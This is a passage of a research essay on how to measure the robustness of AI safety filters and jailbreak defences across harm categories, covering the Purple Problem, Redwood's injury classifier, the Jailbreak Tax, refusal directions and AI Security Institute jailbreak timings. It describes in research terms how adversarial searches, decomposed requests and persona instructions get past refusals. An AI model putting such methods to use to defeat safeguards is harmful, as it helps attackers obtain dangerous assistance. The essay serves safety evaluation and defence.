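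Grader errors also make comparing categories risky. Suppose the filter fails on 1% of attacks in both fraud and biology, and both graders catch 95% of failures. The fraud grader wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, but the biology grader wrongly flags 10% because of their technical language. The measured failure rates would be 2.9% for fraud and almost 11% for biology. The tester would conclude that the filter was much worse at biology, even though only the graders differed.

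These calculations assume that the grader's error rates are the same for every attack. That is probably optimistic, because an attack that changes how the model writes can also change how often the grader detects harm. It is safer to measure error rates separately for each attack method, using answers that method produced.

### Child sexual abuse material and the law

For some categories, more funding won't improve measurement because testers aren't free to run the tests. In the UK, it is a crime to create or possess images of child sexual abuse, even if they are AI-generated. A tester who bypasses an image model's filter and generates such an image may therefore break the law.

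The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law blocks companies from testing whether their models can produce this material, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they try. As a result, developers cannot find out when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. The government announced in November 2025 that it would let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, examine models before release (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*).

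The legal basis is section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges. Testers can use the defence only after Parliament has approved the regulations and a minister has then authorised each tester. The Secretary of State seems not to have made any regulations by early October 2026, so a company that runs such tests in the UK probably still takes the risk that the memorandum describes.

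The planned defence covers offences beyond those involving images of children, including possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. Requesting a fake intimate image is a separate offence on the list, so a test could perhaps be illegal even if the filter blocked the image. Testing with text may also carry legal risk, because the list includes possessing an item with advice on abusing children, and a stored chatbot answer might count as one.

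The Act allows authorisation to be subject to conditions and fees, and to be suspended. The regulations may make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. The government argues in the memorandum that such sanctions may be necessary because the underlying crimes are so serious.

A British authorisation would not protect a tester under another country's law. US federal law also bans possession of computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and it has long lacked a general exception for safety testing. An international company would need legal advice in every country where its testers work or its servers store the output.

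Without authorisation, a tester can try to examine only the layers that act before the model generates anything. For example, the tester could send carefully written requests to the input classifier alone and record which ones it blocks. This would not show whether the model would have refused the unblocked requests, what it would have produced, or whether an output classifier would have stopped it. Authorised testing could fill those gaps, but measuring a low failure rate takes many attempts, each of which may create more of the material. The conditions of authorisation may well limit the number of attempts, and few outsiders could check the results.

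### Nuclear weapons and secrecy

A tester can lawfully ask a chatbot about nuclear weapons, but the people best able to grade the answers have to keep what they know secret. In the US, many of them work for or with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, such as coursework in nuclear engineering. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the NNSA spent a year red-teaming and used the results to draw up a list of warning signs.

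Secrecy made the classifier hard to check. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the NNSA had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could simply share its real examples. Instead, Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 and that the NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly.

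In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

If the classifier's only errors were missed dangerous prompts, then the 5.2% of dangerous prompts it missed made up the 3.8% of all labels that were wrong. Dangerous prompts were therefore about 73% of the test set (3.8 divided by 5.2), leaving only about 80 harmless ones if there were 300 prompts in total. Zero errors on 80 harmless prompts is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3.7%.

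Dangerous prompts are much rarer in real traffic than in a test set where they make up three quarters of the prompts. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about building a nuclear weapon, and the classifier catches about 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag about 95 dangerous ones and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The actual rates could be much better, but a test with 80 harmless prompts is too small to establish that.

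Anthropic first used the classifier on a limited share of its traffic. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that early data suggest it works well on real conversations, but FedScoop notes that it may still flag harmless ones.

Axios reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the NNSA's warning signs left out some route to a weapon, both the training and the test would probably leave it out too, and the detection rate would look just as good. The detection rate also doesn't show how well the classifier would catch requests disguised by an attacker who had studied it. The test measures only whether the classifier recognises a dangerous conversation, not whether Claude's answer would have contained correct weapons information, which only people with the right clearance could judge.

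### Biological weapons and gated question sets

In biology, much of the relevant science is public, and the main obstacle to testing is that the materials can be dangerous. A good question about a pathogen may show a reader which step in a process matters most, and a detailed answer key would be worse. Test designers therefore often restrict who can see their questions. Marshall and colleagues offer BioTIER, their graded set of biology questions, to AI developers for testing models before release, and post the models' refusal rates on a public tracker.

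Gating also helps keep the questions out of training data, but outsiders have to take the quality of the questions largely on trust. If a model's refusal rate rises between two versions of a gated test, a reader can't easily tell whether the filter has improved or the questions have become more obvious.

BioTIER measures whether a model answers, without checking whether the answer is correct. This makes grading much easier, because recognising a refusal takes far less expertise than checking a protocol. It also suits a policy under which ordinary users should get no answer. But a model that confidently invents a useless protocol fails just as badly as one that gives a working protocol, so a BioTIER failure rate cannot be compared with a fraud failure rate from a grader that scores usefulness.

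Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, measure knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 1,273 such questions on biosecurity. A program can grade them instantly from an answer key, but a score doesn't clearly show how dangerous a model is. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that fails 75% of a test's questions. If the 25% it gets right together explain how to complete one weapons task, the model poses a serious risk despite its low score.

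One proposal is to organise questions around the tasks an attacker would have to complete, including tasks that involve little biology, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. The first version covers only bacteria.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public biology tests. Epoch AI considers a poor score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test in their own specialities, but even this test cannot measure whether an attacker has the manual skill to do the work or could get into a suitable laboratory without attracting attention.

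Companies' private tests might cover more, but they are hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without help from Claude. The baseline score with only the internet was 25%, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the baseline. Epoch AI points out that this would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and the published account did not specify the scale. It is reasonable to keep dangerous details secret, but disclosing the range of a scoring scale would pose little risk.

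The most direct test is to give beginners harmless laboratory tasks and see whether a model helps them. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial of this kind with models from mid-2025. It found no statistically significant benefit overall, though there were signs of one on some individual steps. The trial had limited power to detect a difference because so many people in both groups failed to complete the whole process. Such trials are also too slow and expensive to repeat every time a developer changes a filter. Epoch AI adds that they could overstate the risk, because the harmless task may be too easy or the laboratory may provide equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. Epoch AI says they could also understate it, because a real attacker might be more determined than a volunteer and have much more time.

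Ackerman and colleagues raise a problem that none of these methods solves. Low-skilled attackers are more likely than experts to attempt a biological attack, and they stand to gain most from a model's help. But they may ask the same basic questions as an innocent beginner. Even a grader who knows all the relevant biology could then have no way to decide whether the filter should have blocked the exchange.

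## The argument for testing on an easy stand-in category

Few testers can grade an answer about a pathogen, but anyone can check whether a model has printed a particular word. The case for testing the word instead runs from the easier task to the harder one:

1. The same machinery enforces all of a system's bans.
2. A sharply defined ban is the easiest kind to enforce.
3. Therefore, a filter that cannot enforce a sharply defined ban will not enforce a vague one.

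"Machinery" here means whatever turns the developer's rule into behaviour, such as refusal training, classifiers or standing instructions to the model. A ban is sharply defined if a program or an untrained reader can always tell whether an output breaks it. A ban on printing a particular word is sharply defined in this sense, unlike a ban on giving dangerous help with biology.

The conclusion applies only when a filter fails the test on a clearly defined ban. If vague bans are harder to enforce, a filter can easily pass that test and still fail on a vague ban.

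Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same reasoning to the whole study of attacks on language models. They argue that researchers who can't make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems have little hope with fuzzier ones. Their precedent is earlier work on image classifiers, in which the attacker could change each pixel only slightly. Even that problem is largely unsolved after a decade of work. A classifier that failed this test was certainly insecure, because a real attacker could make the same small changes. Since real attackers can also make larger changes, a classifier might still be insecure after passing.

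The pixel limit restricts the attacker without changing the target, so any attack that succeeds in the test would also succeed outside it. An easy stand-in category doesn't offer this certainty, because it changes the target. Making a model print a forbidden word doesn't yield a weapons protocol, so the inference from one to the other holds only if both premises do.

### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) divides building a filter into two stages: defining which outputs are unsafe, then enforcing that definition. Suppose the definition covers any answer that names a listed pathogen. The definition has failed if an attacker gets a useful protocol that never names the pathogen, and enforcement has failed if the protocol does name it. Most tests can't show which stage failed.

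To isolate enforcement, Kim and colleagues chose a definition that can't be wrong. An output is unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make, across 17 topics. They used 2,841 for training, 426 for tuning and 285 for the final test.

They then trained three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to avoid the word "purple". The models learned from pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, to prefer the one without. After training, the models avoided the word on every ordinary test question and still gave sensible answers.

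Kim and colleagues next tested an automated attack by someone with full access to the models' parameters. Under this attack, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Retraining them on examples of the attack restored a perfect score against fresh attacks of the same kind. But when Kim and colleagues reran the automated search for attacks against the retrained models, the protection collapsed. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model avoided the word.

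| Model | Before training, ordinary questions | Trained, ordinary questions | Trained, attacked | Retrained, same kind of attack | Retrained, renewed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 11.6% | 100% | 1.1% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 10.9% | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 15.1% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |

A tester who stopped at the fourth column of percentages would have reported the problem solved. Llama-2-chat even resisted the renewed search until the researchers changed its set-up, so a less persistent team might have declared that model safe.

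Retraining did make attacks harder to find. Against Llama-IT, the search took 100 steps before any retraining, more than 500 after the first round and 2,300 after the second. The longer search might deter some real attackers, but the percentages don't reflect this, because they measure how widely an attack works once somebody has found it.

Kim and colleagues also tried three defences that examine or alter the user's message before it reaches the trained model. Two stopped almost all of the original attacks. Once the attacker adapted to the defence, none of the three kept the word out more than 37.5% of the time on any model.

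Output filtering passed the test. A program that searches each finished answer and blocks any containing "purple" cannot fail, because the filter and the definition of failure are the same string search.

Real benchmarks can have the same loophole. DecodingTrust measures toxicity with an automatic scorer, and by that measure GPT-4 gave toxic answers 41% of the time. When Kim and colleagues also used the scorer to block answers, the rate fell to zero, with no loss on a standard reading test. The scorer's mistakes remained, but the benchmark could no longer detect them. A bad definition can also block too much. When the researchers used HarmBench's classifier as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers on the reading test.

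### Whether one machinery enforces every ban

Kim and colleagues conclude that their results cast serious doubt on whether current methods can enforce more complicated definitions. That conclusion follows only if the methods that failed on "purple" are the same ones used to guard against serious harm.

An easy category can stand in for serious ones to some extent. Developers teach models to refuse requests about fraud, hate and weapons with the same general kind of training that Kim and colleagues used, and a flaw in that method should show up whatever the topic. Kim and colleagues also found that more training questions alone would not fix the weakness, so the problem was not simply too little training.

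But the same method can produce bans of very different strength. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instructed three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model not to answer mathematics questions. Before any attack, the smallest refused 69.5% of the questions, the middle one 99.6% and the largest 78.3%. Because refusal rates varied this much within one model family, a ban that three academics trained into a small open model is only a rough guide to one that a large company trained into its flagship.

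The results for "purple" also depended heavily on the layer of defense. Refusal training and checks on the user's message failed, while the check on the output withstood the attacks. Some commercial systems now rely on output checks much more than the typical chatbot of 2024 did. Anthropic's combined classifier let through only two serious attacks from human attackers, who had far less access than the attackers in Kim and colleagues' tests. Nobody could have predicted that record from the failure of refusal training in a small model.

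The premise is therefore safer when applied to one layer at a time. An attack that defeats trained refusal on an easy topic is fair evidence about trained refusal on a serious one. It is weaker evidence about the whole system, and no evidence about a dedicated safeguard that the easy request never triggered.

### Whether a sharp ban is the easiest to enforce

The best evidence for this premise is that software can enforce a clearly defined ban almost perfectly. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models on the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain other words. When software removed the forbidden words from the model's options as it wrote, compliance was nearly perfect by construction.

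Models that had to follow the rule unaided mostly did well. Even with nobody attacking it, though, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b complied 72.2% of the time with its reasoning step switched off, compared with 24.7% when it had no rule to follow. With reasoning switched on, it complied 92.3% of the time in one version of the game and 87.1% in another.

Telling a model which word to avoid can even backfire. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 such prompts, including one that asked for the capital of France but forbade the word "Paris", and found that the instruction sometimes made the forbidden word more probable. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) describes a similar rebound, though it measured the probabilities that models assigned to single English words, not the text they wrote. Both papers study instructions in the prompt, so they are less relevant to bans that developers train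 into a model.

A sharply defined ban may also be hard to enforce because the forbidden word is useful. A model that must avoid "purple" has to withhold the best answer to some innocent questions about paint, while a ban on nerve agent recipes interferes with far fewer ordinary conversations.

The length of the forbidden output also matters. The ban on "purple" fails as soon as that one word appears, while a weapons protocol may need hundreds of words. Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of getting past the filter at each token, independently of the other tokens. It will obtain a forbidden one-token word 99% of the time, but an unbroken 500-token answer only about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Assuming independence overstates the filter's strength, since a model that has begun to comply often continues. However, an output classifier that rescores the answer at every token has many chances to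 stop a long one.

However, a dangerous idea can take many forms. An attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, but can't do the same with the spelling of "purple". Rando and colleagues raise this tactic as an objection to the view that jailbreaks should be fairly easy to prevent because a model must never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context.

The premise that a ban on the stand-in category is easier to enforce is probably true of the final check on an output, but doubtful for trained refusal. When a string search can detect violations, a clearly defined ban is about as easy to enforce as any ban can be. A model that relies on trained refusal may have more trouble avoiding a common word than an unusual and obviously dangerous subject.

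### A narrow ban on a serious harm

Later work moved closer to the target category. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a system could reliably refuse one serious kind of request, for help making a bomb. They counted an answer as a failure only if it contained accurate detail that the user had not supplied, enough for a middle-school pupil to build a lethal device.

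They tested seven commercial models, three versions of a model with extra training against attacks, and six classifiers, including one of their own. Every defence failed against at least one kind of attack. They counted a classifier as broken if catching all the successful attacks would have meant refusing more than 5% of harmless requests. Their own classifier did best on most attacks, but it missed one of 321 attacks they had collected from existing benchmarks. In a public challenge, participants found six ways past it in more than 3,000 attempts.

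This supports the pessimistic conclusion of the Purple Problem without inferring failures on weapons from failures on a word. It also raises a difficulty for the Purple Problem. Wang and colleagues refused to count attacks that merely force a model to print a chosen string, because even a model with random parameters, which knows nothing, could be vulnerable to them. Most failures on "purple" would not qualify as the "competent" failures they wanted, in which the model uses its knowledge to help the attacker.

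The exclusion seems right for a tester worried about weapons. Wang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that administers computers and could destroy data with one short command. The exclusion would be wrong for that system, because a forbidden string is close to being the target category.

All of these models are old by now. Rando and colleagues accept that newer ones are probably harder to attack on average, but argue that performance against the best attacks has barely improved. They add that poor evaluation makes progress hard to measure in either direction, which is much of why they want sharply defined problems. Two of the four, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, also worked on *The Jailbreak Tax*, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of the approach.

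### Redwood's injury classifier

An easy category can also stand in for a kind of failure that nobody can safely produce. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether training could make a system reliable enough to avoid even a single catastrophic error. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), they used injuries in stories as a substitute for a catastrophe.

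Their system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury to any character. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier rejected those it judged to introduce an injury. They chose injuries because people without special expertise could recognise them and because fairly small models could do the task. A story can imply a wound without mentioning it, so this ban was much vaguer than the one on "purple", but the stories were still far easier to grade than a weapons protocol.

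The researchers trained a first classifier and then attacked it in three rounds: first with people working unaided, then with automatic rewordings of earlier attacks, and finally with people using a software tool. After each round, they added the successful attacks to the training data.

| Measure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
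| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training roughly doubled the work an attacker had to do. It had no visible effect on ordinary text, where the first classifier already missed fewer than one injury in a thousand. There were only two misses to compare, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

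The classifier achieved this with a very strict threshold. The researchers rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, and so threw away a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little damage, because the system could write another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. But a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be useless, so the finding that strict filtering does little damage depends on the stand-in and wouldn't carry over to most of the filters that concern a tester.

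Redwood Research originally described the task as analogous to work that future engineers would need to do to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It later added a note to the announcement saying that its tone had been overly positive. Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz, explained why in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and it fell well short. One of the researchers had since found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes, in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave that example a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

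Further checks suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of attack examples harmless, although most contained injuries. Ziegler also suspected that some of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attacks it had seen. He speculated that the result was poor because the paid attackers had mostly written borderline cases, the team had updated the classifier too rarely, and the model was small.

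Ziegler's last criticism was that a classifier could fail on the stand-in simply because it did not understand that a sentence described an injury, whereas the catastrophes that worried Redwood require a system to do something skilful. A bigger model would have improved the score, but the team would not have learned much about those catastrophes. Ziegler proposed tasks that only a capable model could fail, an idea that Wang and colleagues later built into their test.

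He also did not treat the disappointing result as proof that the goal was out of reach, since better execution or an easier setting might have succeeded. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from failure on the stand-in. The project might have failed because of a limit of the training method, a small model or a few avoidable mistakes, and only a limit of the method would clearly have mattered for a serious category. Wang and colleagues, who compare their project with Redwood's, used much stronger classifiers and still fell short of perfect reliability, so model size was probably not the whole explanation.

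### The Jailbreak Tax

A stand-in can also help measure what an attacker gains after getting past the filter. Souly and colleagues found that common attack methods could weaken a model's answers, but most harmful requests have no answer key to mark those answers against. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used subjects that do have one. They made models refuse questions in mathematics and biology, used attacks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers.

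They imposed the ban by writing it into the model's standing instructions, training the model on examples of refusals, or rewording mathematics problems to trigger the model's existing safeguards. For example, a sum about apples might become a sum about bombs, with the same numbers and answer.

The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy without the ban − accuracy after the attack) / accuracy without the ban.

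Accuracy after the attack is measured only on questions the model answered, so refusals don't inflate the tax. Without a ban, the middle-sized Llama model solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack with a 91% tax would leave it solving about 8%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks across five sets of questions, and the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. They found no clear link between how often an attack got past the ban and its tax. The tax was no lower for larger models, and harder problems did not consistently raise it. Some attacks left accuracy intact, which shows that the ban had not damaged the underlying ability.

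An attack success rate in an easy category can overstate the danger even when the grader correctly recognises every refusal. For example, two attacks might both defeat the filter on 90% of requests, but one leaves the model capable while the other leaves it unable to do primary school arithmetic.

Drawing conclusions about weapons still requires assuming that an attack which disrupts reasoning about mathematics also disrupts reasoning about pathogens. Nikolić and colleagues tested part of this assumption with 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and found that some attacks substantially reduced accuracy there too, although choosing among four answers is very different from planning laboratory work.

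They also tested whether the effect held under real safeguards. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the mathematics problems that they had reworded to sound dangerous. Two of the attacks got it to answer more than 99% of these problems, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. To check that strange wording hadn't caused the drop, they compared the results with problems about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects.

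The effect carried over from artificial bans to a commercial model's own safeguards, but it was much smaller there. The 92% figure would have greatly overestimated how much a real attacker would lose. The models and question sets also differed, so the type of ban may not explain the whole gap.

The tax may have shrunk since then. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) states the opposite conclusion in its title, and the models that Nikolić and colleagues attacked date from 2024. An earlier test with AI agents also found little loss of capability, though it used only one attack method. Until someone repeats the comparison on a current system, it seems unwise to assume that a successful attack will make the answers useless.

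### What a failure and a pass are worth

The argument's conclusion is too strong because both premises are only roughly true. A filter might fail on an easy category but work on a serious one. Even so, failure on the easy category can raise the probability of a serious weakness, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the increase.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a filter is weak on biological weapons. Filters that are weak there fail a phishing test 40% of the time, and filters that are strong there fail it 5% of the time. After a failure on phishing, the probability of weakness on biological weapons is

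(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89.

After a pass, it is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 filters, 500 are weak and 500 are strong. On phishing, 200 of the weak filters and 25 of the strong ones fail, so weak filters account for 200 of the 225 failures, or 89%. Of the 775 filters that pass, 300 are weak.

A failure therefore raises the probability by 39 percentage points, while a pass lowers it by only 11. The tester will see a pass more than three quarters of the time, so this test will usually provide only slight reassurance.

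These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table keeps the starting probability at 50% and varies how often each type of filter fails the easy test.

| Weak filters that fail | Strong filters that fail | Probability of weakness after a failure | Probability of weakness after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
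| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

If strong filters fail as often as weak ones, the test gives no information about a filter's strength, even if the failures look dramatic. Strong filters might fail often because the developer didn't bother to protect the easy topic, because the ban is hard to enforce for reasons specific to it, as with a ban on a common word, or because the grader raises false alarms.

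The last row reverses the usual asymmetry. A very powerful attack on an easy category will break nearly every filter, so a failure means little and a pass is impressive. The Purple Problem may be close to this case. The attacker had full access to the models and eventually defeated every version that relied on training, so a failure under those conditions would not easily distinguish good refusal training from bad.

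The result also depends on the starting probability. If the tester has good reason to think that only 10% of filters like this one are weak on biological weapons, then under the original assumptions, a failure on phishing raises the probability that this filter is weak on them to 47%. That is high enough to justify an expensive test of the serious category, but not to announce that the filter is broken.

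A pass in one easy category is weak evidence, and passes in more easy categories may add little. The argument for using a stand-in depends on the same machinery enforcing every ban, so the results are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent among weak filters and among strong ones, passes in two easy categories would lower the probability that the filter is weak from 50% to 29%, and passes in four would lower it to 14%. If any filter that passes one easy test would pass them all, four passes would lower the probability only to 39%, the same as one pass.

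## When results carry over from one category to another

Results tend to carry over between two categories when the same protection covers both, and tend not to when one has a dedicated safeguard. A tester who wants to use a stand-in category therefore needs to know which protections it shares with the target category. Researchers have studied this for trained refusal by examining models' internals.

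### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a request, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. They can average the points for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and take the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depended on a single direction of this kind. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed it, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

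If one direction in a model's activations controlled every refusal, then refusals of requests about phishing, racist jokes and nerve agents would all depend on it. A tester could pick the easiest topic, see whether an attack suppressed that direction, and expect the result to hold for the other topics.

Later work suggests this is too simple. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which refusal involved several independent directions, or a cone of directions. They also cite evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness partly separately from the decision to refuse it.

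That separation may explain why some attacks carry over better than others. Suppose a model recognises 98% of fraud requests and 80% of biological weapons requests as harmful, and refuses 95% of the requests it recognises. It then refuses 93% of all fraud requests and 76% of all biological weapons requests. If an attack doesn't affect recognition but cuts the refusal rate for recognised requests from 95% to 10%, the model refuses 10% of fraud requests and 8% of biological weapons requests, so the two categories become almost equally easy to attack. An attack that hides the subject from the model affects recognition instead, so its success with fraud would be much weaker evidence that it works for biological weapons.

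This would fit the results of Maple and colleagues, in which attacks narrowed the differences between hazards. But those results are averages over eight models, so the gaps could be larger in individual models.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested how well a model's position along a refusal-related direction predicts whether an attack succeeds. They sent the same 50 attacked requests to Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta, under six sets of standing instructions. Five gave the model a personality, such as agreeable or neurotic, and the sixth was the default. They used the model's internal state just before it answered to learn the direction that best separated successful attacks from failed ones.

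When one successful attack and one failed attack were picked at random, the model's position along this direction identified the success about 97% of the time. The average position under each set of instructions also rose and fell with the attack success rate, with a correlation of 0.94 based on only six points. When they tested the same direction on role instructions that real users had shared, such as "English Translator", the 97% fell to 89% and the correlation to 0.61. In this part of the work, they studied one old model and one attack, and they don't claim that the direction causes the outcome.

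In their other experiments, changing only the personality of a smaller Llama model raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58% of 50 requests. On another model, with a different attack, a change of personality cut the rate from 54% to 2%. Someone who tests fraud requests on a plain chatbot and biology requests on one set up as a tutor could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference between the topics.

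### A defence built from one kind of harm

A more direct way to test whether categories share a weakness is to fix it in one category and see whether the others improve. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* with models that accept images and text. These models are more likely to answer a harmful request when a picture comes with it. For one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, even a blank picture raised the attack success rate by 28 percentage points on a standard set of requests.

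They took 50 harmful requests that a model had answered and 50 that it had refused, averaged the internal representations of each group, and calculated the direction from the refused average to the answered one. Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful requests with harmless ones, but here both groups are harmful and only the model's behaviour differs. If **d** is this direction, with length 1, and Δ**h** is the change that a picture makes to the model's representation **h**, then

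s = Δ**h** · **d**

measures how far the picture pushes the model towards answering. When s makes up more than a fifth of the length of Δ**h**, the defence subtracts that part:

**h**′ = **h** − s**d**.

Suppose a picture moves the model's representation 3 units towards answering and 4 units at right angles to that, and the 4 units encode what the picture shows. The total movement is 5 units. Because 3/5 is well above the threshold of a fifth, the defence removes the 3 units and keeps the 4. The model can still describe the picture but is again likely to refuse.

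Wei and colleagues then calculated the direction from one category of harm and tested the defence on the other four. The table gives the attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Category tested | No defence | Defence built from one other category | Defence used in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 76.7% | 3.8–6.4% | 4.0% |
| Financial harm | 90.7% | 19.8–25.4% | 23.3% |
| Privacy violations | 85.3% | 10.9–13.8% | 11.3% |
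| Self-harm | 80.0% | 7.6–10.6% | 8.7% |
| Violence | 92.0% | 13.0–15.2% | 14.0% |

The category that supplied the examples made little difference. A defence built from requests about hurting animals worked nearly as well against financial crime as one built from privacy violations. Removing a random direction instead of the calculated one had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from simply disturbing the model.

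But some categories remained less safe than others. The failure rate for financial harm stayed at roughly 20% to 25% whichever category the defence came from, while the rate for animal harm never rose above 6.4%. A tester who saw the defence work on animal harm would have been right to expect a large improvement on financial harm, but not an equally low failure rate.

The experiment covers one small, old model with no dedicated safeguard that could have treated the categories differently. None of the five categories involves weapons, and the defence acts only on the effect of a picture, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about attacks in text. The shared weakness may also be smaller in newer models. Wei and colleagues tested a more recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B, without comparing categories, and it answered only 2.4% of the same kind of requests before they added any defence.

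Kabir and Tiganj found a similar pattern in reverse. Damage to a small model's refusals in one category spread to most others, with privacy as the main exception. In Wei and colleagues' work, however, the privacy-based defence worked about as well as the rest. The disagreement could come from the models, the methods or the requests, so testers should probably be wary of using privacy as a stand-in for other categories until the cause is known.

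### Ten minutes and five hours

The evidence so far comes from open models protected by little beyond trained refusal. Large commercial systems have more layers of protection, and their results in one category can be badly misleading about another. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the comparison that Davies described in his talk, in which experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for non-biological requests and 5 hours to find one for biological requests on the same model. In both cases, the jailbreak drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

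These are the times it took to find an attack. Once someone has found the five-hour attack, another person might be able to use it in minutes, so the biological safeguard is not necessarily thirty times as good at stopping a known attack.

Two other comparisons by the AI Security Institute suggest that the difficulty of attacking a model on biology probably depends on the developer's safeguards, not just on the subject. Experts broke one model's safeguards on biological requests in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. A second model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new and complex attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, obtaining answers to 98% and 89% of the requests. Among very recent models, one developer's took 30 minutes to break on biological misuse and another's took 5 hours. If the subject itself made these attacks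 difficult, the weaker models should have been hard to break too.

General capability doesn't explain much either. In a public competition that the Institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

Like Davies, the Institute attributes the gap mainly to the effort developers put into defending a few categories. It adds that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend without hindering honest users. A filter that blocked every email asking customers to confirm their details would stop many legitimate messages from banks, but hardly anyone has an innocent need for instructions on spreading a pathogen. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from developers' choices, and partly from some topics being easier to defend.

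Protection can also vary within a category. The Institute found that some malicious requests got direct answers without any jailbreak, while others in the same category did not. A result for one question may therefore not carry over to another question on the same subject.

The thirtyfold gap comes from a single comparison on one unnamed model, and the Institute doesn't specify which non-biological requests its experts used. The figure dates from December 2025, and developers have since strengthened protections in other categories, as OpenAI did for cyberattack requests. A tester today can't assume that biology is the only category with special protection, or that the gap is as wide as it was.

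### How Constitutional Classifiers separate the categories

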